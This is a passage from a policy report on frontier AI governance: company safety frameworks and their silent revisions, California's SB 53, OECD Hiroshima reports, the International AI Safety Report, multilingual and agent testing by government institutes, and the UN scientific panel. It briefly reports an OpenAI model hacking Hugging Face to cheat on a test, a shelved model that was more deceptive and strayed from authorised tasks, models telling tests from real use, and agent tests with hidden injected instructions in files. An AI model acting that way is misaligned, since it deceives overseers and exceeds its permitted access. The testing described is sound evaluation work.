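| G42 | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
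| Microsoft | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | After | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | After | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | After | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | After | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | After | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | After | No | No | No | 8% |

Thresholds and a promise to stop are the core of the Seoul pledge. Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements in writing at the end of 2025, and three of those six had frameworks before Seoul.

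*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. The median score was 18%. The three early companies averaged 29%, and the nine later ones averaged 16%.

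Two late adopters, G42 and Meta, scored higher than Google DeepMind, an early one, although Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Money does not explain the gap between early and late adopters, since Microsoft and Amazon scored below the average of the early three. The early companies had written their frameworks before anyone asked them to and had already revised them, which may matter more.

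*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found something similar for the 2023 pledges. It scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their pledges, and the early signatories tended to do best. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights. The 17% probably understates what companies do to protect them, since they have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

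### What the frameworks leave vague

A low SaferAI score does not mean a company has broken the Seoul pledge. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding standard and judged only what the frameworks contain, so a company with good practices but a thin framework scores badly. However, some of the weaknesses they found are directly relevant to the pledge.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. Thresholds can be more precise, as in OpenAI's framework, which classifies AI as critically dangerous if, among other things, it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

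A precise threshold can be lax. xAI measures its models' honesty with the MASK test, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's framework allows deployment if the model is dishonest less than half the time on the test.

Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause development. They use phrases such as "may consider", and senior executives usually have the final say. For example, OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk, though its board may reverse the decision.

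Several companies tie their promises to what competitors do. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might never reach it. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them.

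These clauses make sense in the game of restraint and racing, where a company that stops alone loses ground and prevents little harm. But the Seoul pledge makes no exception for what competitors do. If every company sets its standards by what the others do, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs.

The frameworks are weakest on the risk of humans losing control of an AI system. The median score for measures against it was 6%, mostly because companies described research they intended to do. That may be honest, since nobody has a proven method, but it means companies have little in place yet to fulfil their pledge to keep this risk below a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers company practices as well as documents, gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The institute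 campaigns for stricter controls on AI, which may affect its grades.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing clause on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft included specific thresholds for cyberattack abilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests, without the model report that the draft had led readers to expect. The final framework in August left the thresholds out, so someone reading only that version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a large group of experts, notes that outside checks of compliance are still limited, partly because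 there are no standard audits.

### Revising the promises

xAI was not the only company to loosen its framework after the Paris deadline. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the main text.

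Companies also lengthened their frameworks with 173 new commitments, nearly half of them in Meta's 2026 revision and Anthropic's February 2026 revision. If these additions count as improvements, the share of changes that loosened a framework drops to 48%.

The Seoul pledge allows revisions but requires companies to explain them publicly, and Zhu's other measure comes close to testing whether they do. For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of its changes. For 64% of the significant changes in those revisions, a reader of the account would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not even hint at the change. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

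Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and for all the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. Seven of the eight revisions showed the tendency to announce strengthened commitments more clearly.

Anthropic made the most important single revision in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped its promises to pause even if competitors carried on. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining this at length. Anthropic therefore did much of what the Seoul commitments required on openness but gave up what they required on stopping. The Future of Life Institute's next report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), called for Anthropic to reverse the change.

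Zhu found 86 significant changes in version 3.0, and Anthropic's explanation failed to clearly identify 58 of them. One of those 58 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. In the previous version, that list had one entry, sophisticated cyberattacks.

Anthropic had the highest SaferAI score and the oldest framework, so it was the signatory most likely to keep a burdensome promise with no penalty for breaking it. Its reversal fits the prediction that such promises will not last while rivals keep going.

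OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the launch while its competitors continued to release models.

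The Seoul pledge probably had little to do with OpenAI's decision to hold back the model. OpenAI already had a framework before Seoul. By September 2026 it also faced fines in California for breaking its own framework, and a model that deceives its users is harder to sell. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set the company back only weeks. Still, it shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model because of its own tests.

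The companies' next joint promises, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, did not extend the Seoul pledge. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's government announced, developers agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither deals with severe risks. Anthropic had already been publishing usage statistics for a year, so the first promise required little new from some signatories.

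### From pledge to law

When the companies signed at Seoul, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, welcomed their promise to halt dangerous models. He added that formal regulation would eventually have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Nineteen months later, on 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice with similar requirements.

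| Seoul pledge | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Signatories must give their framework to the EU's AI Office |
| Name thresholds of intolerable risk | The framework must describe any thresholds the company uses for catastrophic risk | Signatories must set measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached |
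| Stop if risks stay above the thresholds | No general duty to stop | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| Explain changes publicly | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a log of changes |

California has written the pledge to publish a framework into law almost intact, but the pledge to stop when risks are too high has been adopted less fully. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets companies decide what to do about such a risk. The EU code goes further, though companies still make the judgement.

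The Seoul pledge deserves part of the credit for these laws, including the EU code, which built on the summits' commitments. The idea of written safety plans was older. METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and in February 2024, three months before Seoul, California lawmakers were considering a bill to require them, which the governor vetoed that September. But by the time the legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, twelve companies had frameworks and could hardly argue that writing one was impractical.

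SB 53 also introduces the first penalty for companies that break their own frameworks, up to $1 million per violation. This is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less, because they cannot be fined for breaking commitments they have removed. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

Some companies seem to be adjusting their documents to the law. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and has moved commitments on security audits there from its main policy. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that five leading developers had published or expanded frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but it thought the documents still had "weak teeth". Zhu found no improvement in how companies explain revisions. Companies failed to identify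 60% of the changes in three revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five made afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect.

Both laws require companies to explain revisions, but a general explanation is enough. Zhu proposes that companies list every significant change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic has already published marked-up copies of five of its revisions, though not of version 3.0, so the proposal would take little work to follow.

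### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI recommends 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content, but sets no thresholds. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it as the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025.

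The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and security to safety research and social benefits. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could answer if it was based in an OECD or GPAI member country or another adherent to the OECD principles. That rule excludes companies based in China. The OECD's monitoring consists of publishing the answers in full, without checking them.

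By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, because 16 of the first 25 reported again. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Amazon, six of the 20 Seoul signatories. Meta, xAI and NVIDIA have never reported. Many of the other reporting organisations are small firms, and one is a private school in Korea that has reported twice. The growing total therefore shows that more organisations are answering the questionnaire, but not that more of the companies building the most capable models are doing so.

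Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about a model, so readers could not easily compare them. Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies tended to say yes without explaining how. Few gave error rates or test results, and most did not separate current practices from planned ones.

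The largest developers' reports were not the most informative. Some only linked to documents the companies had already published, including the safety frameworks, which companies can later change or remove. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary on the first reports, Hersey (2025) noted that companies often cited EU legislation as the basis for their AI governance. This suggests that some of what they reported was compliance with the law rather than a response to the G7's code.

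The best evidence of an effect comes from inside the companies. Participants told the OECD that answering the questions had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues heard much the same. These are the impressions of organisations that chose to take part, and fewer than half of the 17 that had advised on the questionnaire's design submitted a report. Still, if a company had to decide who handles AI incidents before it could answer a question about them, the questionnaire led to a change inside that company.

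Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, according to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because it could put companies that answered honestly at a disadvantage. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But without a comparison, a company gains little from a good report, and the reporting process lacks the public naming that made FATF's list effective.

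The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It is shorter and more structured, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for developers and for companies that only deploy AI. The simpler format and the separate questions respond to complaints about the first version. The OECD (2026) said it would focus particularly on small and medium-sized firms, which will probably add reports faster than it adds information about severe risks. Organisations that report can also receive the brand that G7 leaders promised in 2024, although the OECD warns that the brand does not certify compliance with the code.

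More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version, and the OECD (2026) published their names and encouraged them to report by 1 September. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's site. Those without one included Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and Mistral, which has missed both the target date for its Hiroshima report and the Seoul deadline for its framework. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may simply be late.

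The new version also does not ask organisations which risks they face, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?*. Their results show why the answer would be useful. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, including some of the most important, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it.

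Saeri and colleagues see the Hiroshima framework as an early stage of a process like the one climate reporting went through, in which companies first disclosed emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then used a common format, and finally had to report by law. They cite research finding that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with European peers once the government required them to publish the figures. Emissions are much easier to measure than reductions in AI risk, so mandatory AI reports might have a smaller effect. The Hiroshima framework, unlike the British requirement, is also still voluntary.

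## Joint science: the safety report and the testing network

Safety frameworks and Hiroshima reports contain only what companies choose to disclose about their own models. Governments need other evidence to judge the risks for themselves, and since Bletchley they have set up three joint sources of it: a recurring scientific report, a network of government institutes that test models together, and a panel of scientists at the United Nations. None of this requires a government to restrain its own companies, so joint science should be among the more successful results of these processes.

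### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared assessment of what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they pose, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The team issued shorter updates between the two, including one announced in November 2025 (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*).

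More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on drafts, as did civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of that panel. The 29 include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, whose government has the most influence over frontier developers. The report still drew on American expertise, as its writers include researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton.

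A government that nominates a panel member is also not endorsing the report. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the text does not necessarily reflect the views of the governments that supported it. The United Kingdom contributes more than the other governments. It owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

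The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects of widespread use such as job losses. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio and colleagues thought that current systems could not yet escape human control but were improving at relevant skills such as working independently.

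The report's main theme is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The report describes the options but recommends none.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. METR's figure is for success half the time, an easier standard than reliable success, but the change is still very large.

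In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to risks from the most advanced systems. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, partly to the new UN panel. The report therefore focused more on severe risks just as the summits were moving away from them. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote approvingly of thresholds for dangerous capabilities in his foreword to the report, but the declaration from his own summit that month left them out.

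### Who has used the report

The strongest claims that the report has influenced law come from a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). According to that summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on the international report and on a separate report that the state commissioned. Participants also said that the international report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law.

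Both claims are plausible but second-hand. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, and the summary does not identify the Chinese law or quote the wording it shares with the report. The three categories are distinctive enough to trace through Chinese drafts, as one can trace the OECD's definition of AI through European ones. California legislators could instead have found the same ideas in the state's own report.

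Other uses are easier to confirm but less significant. Australia's industry department republished the 2026 edition on its website and named the scientist who had represented the country on the advisory panel. The UN scientists' own report cites the 2026 edition repeatedly. These examples show that the report circulates, but not that it has had an effect.

The report is neutral and recommends nothing, which makes its effect unusually hard to establish. Governments cannot comply with it, and an official whom it persuades may well cite the underlying research instead. Its most valuable effect could be that officials from different countries start a negotiation agreeing on the facts. That would leave little trace in statutes, so researchers would be more likely to find it by interviewing negotiators than by searching for citations.

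### A network of government testers

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. At the Seoul summit, several governments agreed that their institutes would cooperate. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India did not join.

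In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the testing network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name suits a group that mostly works on test methods, and it probably made membership easier for an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

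The network's main joint work is three testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each member did in them.

| Exercise | Lead institutes | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Whether safeguards work in ten languages; cybersecurity |
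| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | One closed and one open-weight model for leaks and fraud, both unnamed | Whether AI agents act safely in nine languages; cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, the American institute found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other two exercises also examined whether the testing methods could be trusted.

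### The ten-language test

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the second exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes started with 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated the prompts into nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set, and Singapore's institute tested both models with them. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then judged the same answers, and the published safety scores are based on their judgments.

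One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Resistance to jailbreaking was weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

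The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). These errors were as large as the differences in safety the institutes were trying to measure, so a fully automated test could easily have ranked the languages wrongly.

The judge's most common mistake was accepting an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what a test would need and suggested legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

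Human reviewers also found some answers hard to judge and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid as tests of malicious use. Most results came from a single run, and few languages had more than a handful of reviewers. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative and recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally.

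### The agent test

The third exercise was harder because it tested AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. The strand on leaks and fraud used 158 tasks, half on each, and gave the agents simulated tools so that no mistake could harm anyone.

Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent that refused an innocent task failed, so it could not get a good score by refusing everything.

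In this exercise, the institutes applied lessons from the previous one by using two judge models instead of one, translating the judges' instructions into each language, and having reviewers record problems such as invented facts and inconsistent reasoning. Adan and colleagues report that the judges still disagreed with humans 15 to 41% of the time, depending on the judge, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the earlier exercise, but they suggest that checking agents will need a lot of human work for some time.

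### Who ran the tests, and what came of them

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as running a model in any exercise. This is a limitation for a network meant to spread testing skills, although published reports may leave out some work, and either country may have preferred its role.

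The exercises do not seem to have changed any company's release, and the institutes did not design them to. The models in the first two were already public, the institutes did not publish which model earned which score in the language test, and their published design for the agent test did not name the models. A developer whose model did badly would have felt little pressure. Anonymity probably made cooperation easier, since France might not have wanted other governments to grade Mistral in public. Institutes can affect releases through their own national agreements with companies, which do not depend on the network.

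The network's nearest thing to a standard is a best-practice document it published after a later meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes the document. The exercises could plausibly have improved it, for example by showing that AI judges need human checks in each language. If a regulator or standards body required such checks and cited the network, that would be good evidence that the network had an effect. For now, the clearest result is that the network changed its own methods between one exercise and the next.

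The joint testing has also slowed. The network ran three exercises in about eight months, the third without the United States, but Adan and colleagues found no later one published by October 2026. The network still meets and writes guidance, which is useful but takes less commitment than joint testing.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, and serve as individuals rather than representatives of their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the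 United Nations (2026).

The AI panel completed its assessment in about three months. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years for each assessment cycle, which leaves time for extensive review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A slower process would be useless for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but working this fast leaves more room for errors.

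The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers the severe risks and many other topics, including schools, farming, children's safety and the concentration of AI in a few countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The panel gives unusual attention to neglected languages. It cites a study in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

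The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence of their real-world effectiveness. It plans a separate brief on the subject, which will be most useful if the panel checks what governments would have done anyway.

The panel made no policy recommendations. Its mandate calls for reports that are policy-relevant but not prescriptive, and Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This is a sensible way to keep 40 people from rival countries working together, but the panel did not follow it fully. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between governments, developers and scientists "one promising option", and says that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General "may help". Both statements favour the UN, which hosts the panel, though neither is a formal recommendation.

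### How independent is the panel?

Governments disagreed about the panel's independence before it existed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The Secretary-General called the panel "fully independent" when he presented the preliminary report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

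A week later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and Omidyar Network, a private fund) but does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. A UN office with its own policy agenda coordinates the panel's secretariat. They add that the report warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do.

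They also criticise how the panel handled disagreement. Its mandate is to document where scientists agree and disagree, but the report mostly presents a broad consensus and notes that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings were disputed, or by how many members.

Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. They say it is unclear whether governments filter the AI panel's text, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. But the AI panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. The complaint about declarations of interest is much stronger, since the European Medicines Agency already publishes them for individual experts and the AI panel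 could easily do the same before its full report.

### Two reports with one chair

The two reports agree on a good deal. Both describe the evidence dilemma, warn about biological and cyber misuse, and conclude that methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are inadequate. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent assessments, because Bengio leads or co-leads both projects, at least four other members of the UN panel had previously contributed to the safety report, and the panel cites that report as a source.

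The UN panel and the safety report have different kinds of authority. The panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, so a government without an AI industry can treat the panel's findings as partly its own. The safety report has a narrower group of sponsors but goes deeper. It spends about 150 pages on general-purpose AI, while the UN panel's report covers a much wider range of topics in fewer than 60. A regulator deciding how to test a frontier model would get more from the safety report, while a ministry in a country that buys its AI from abroad might get more from the UN report.

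### Is the science the most durable product?

In 2025, Velasco and colleagues counted the safety report among the summits' early achievements, along with the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' Seoul commitments. Bengio and other contributors to the report helped write that assessment, but the report's later history supports it. While the summits dropped the concerns behind the declaration and companies weakened many of their commitments, the report continued through three changes of host and became more focused on severe risks. This is largely because it kept the same chair and had staff from a British institute whose work did not depend on who hosted the next summit.

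The claim is less convincing for all the international bodies together. The OECD's definition of AI is now in EU law and a treaty, where it would remain in force even if the OECD stopped working on AI. Scientists have to rewrite the safety report for every edition, with money and staff that a British government could withdraw. The joint tests have been even less durable, with no new exercise published for more than a year.

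The joint scientific work has also lasted partly because governments can ignore it. If a future edition of the safety report called a specific capability too dangerous to release, some sponsors might be less willing to fund the next one. The UN panel is safer for a while because its members' terms run until early 2029, but it also depends on donors. Both projects rely heavily on Bengio, and neither has yet had to replace him.

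## Whether these bodies could carry frontier safety commitments

A commitment to limit frontier AI would require more of governments than sponsoring a scientific report, which they can then ignore. Under such a commitment, a government or company would sooner or later have to delay or give up a model that it wanted. In 2026 more than twenty heads of government and ministers, the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of the largest AI companies called for commitments of this kind. Some of them wanted the existing international bodies to do part of the work.

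### What a serious commitment needs

A commitment that could hold back a frontier model would need at least six things:

1. A threshold that outsiders can measure, which an undefined word such as "severe" does not provide.
2. Information about models before release. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in order to cheat on a test, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. OpenAI was still testing the model, according to Tanner and colleagues, so a check at the time of release would have come too late.
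3. A check by people whom the developer does not control.
4. A cost for breaking the promise that is larger than the gain from breaking it.
5. The United States and China. They have most of the computing power for AI, and the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to a Stanford index that Hajdari cites.
6. Revision about as fast as the technology changes.

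The first four requirements correspond to parts of the game of restraint and racing. The threshold defines what counts as racing, information and checks determine *p*, the chance of detection, and the penalty is *c*. The other two requirements concern who plays the game and how long its rules stay relevant.

It is hard to meet all six at once. China, for example, did not join the Seoul statement, in which ministers planned to set thresholds. The table compares the five bodies and the network of government testing institutes against the list.

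| Body | Measurable threshold | Information on unreleased models | Independent check | Cost for breach | US and China | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | None | None | None; governments report on themselves | None | US only, though China backed the G20 version | Twice since 2019 |
| GPAI | None | None | None | None | US only | Ministers meet about once a year |
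| UNESCO Recommendation | Some clear rules, none on frontier AI | None | Consultants who work with the government concerned | None | Both until the US leaves at the end of 2026 | Same text since 2021 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | None | Whatever companies choose to report | None; the OECD publishes answers unchecked | None | US only | New questionnaire after 15 months |
| AI summits | Each company sets its own under the Seoul pledge | Whatever companies choose to publish | None | None | Both signed the main text in 2023 and 2026 | Next summit 16 months after the last |
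| Testing network | None | None through the joint exercises | Yes, but its joint tests have not held up any release | None | US only | Three exercises in eight months, then none published |

None of these bodies can impose serious consequences for breaking a commitment, and none has a right to examine a model before its release. Some of the network's members examine unreleased models under their own agreements with developers. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers agreed to these tests voluntarily, and China is not involved in them.

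### How much changes between two summits

The New Delhi summit took place in February 2026 and the Geneva summit is due in June 2027, 16 months later. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds for the whole period:

16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.44 doublings, and 2^4.44 ≈ 22

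The best models at the time of the Geneva summit would then complete tasks about 22 times as long as those at the time of the New Delhi summit could. The UN scientific panel estimates a slower doubling time of four to seven months, which would make the tasks 5 to 16 times as long.

Suppose the governments in New Delhi had agreed on a threshold for task length, and the best model at the time had reached a quarter of it. At the pace METR estimates, a developer would make the two doublings needed to reach the threshold by September 2026, about seven months later, and the best models would be at more than five times the threshold by the Geneva summit. Even if task length doubled every seven months, a developer would reach the threshold after 14 months, two months before ministers met again.

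The intervals between summits have also grown while AI development has sped up, though each host had practical reasons for its date. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley Park, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris.

The calculation is only a rough guide to risk. A model that can complete a task 22 times as long is not 22 times as dangerous, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The trend could also slow. But a threshold for biological or cyber risk would have the same problem if the relevant ability improved even half as fast.

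Governments would therefore do better to agree on who sets the thresholds, and who can change them between summits, than to write a number into a declaration. Checks on individual models can more easily keep up with the pace of change. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Thirty days is about a quarter of METR's doubling time.

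### Évian and the UN Global Dialogue

As holder of the G7 presidency, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders at Évian in June 2026. The lunch was an unusually good opportunity to discuss limits, since the governments of seven large economies and most of the leading Western developers were present. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders called for AI systems suited to the age of their users and for joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. Otherwise their talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had launched the new version of its questionnaire less than three weeks earlier.

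By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about what role the US government should have.

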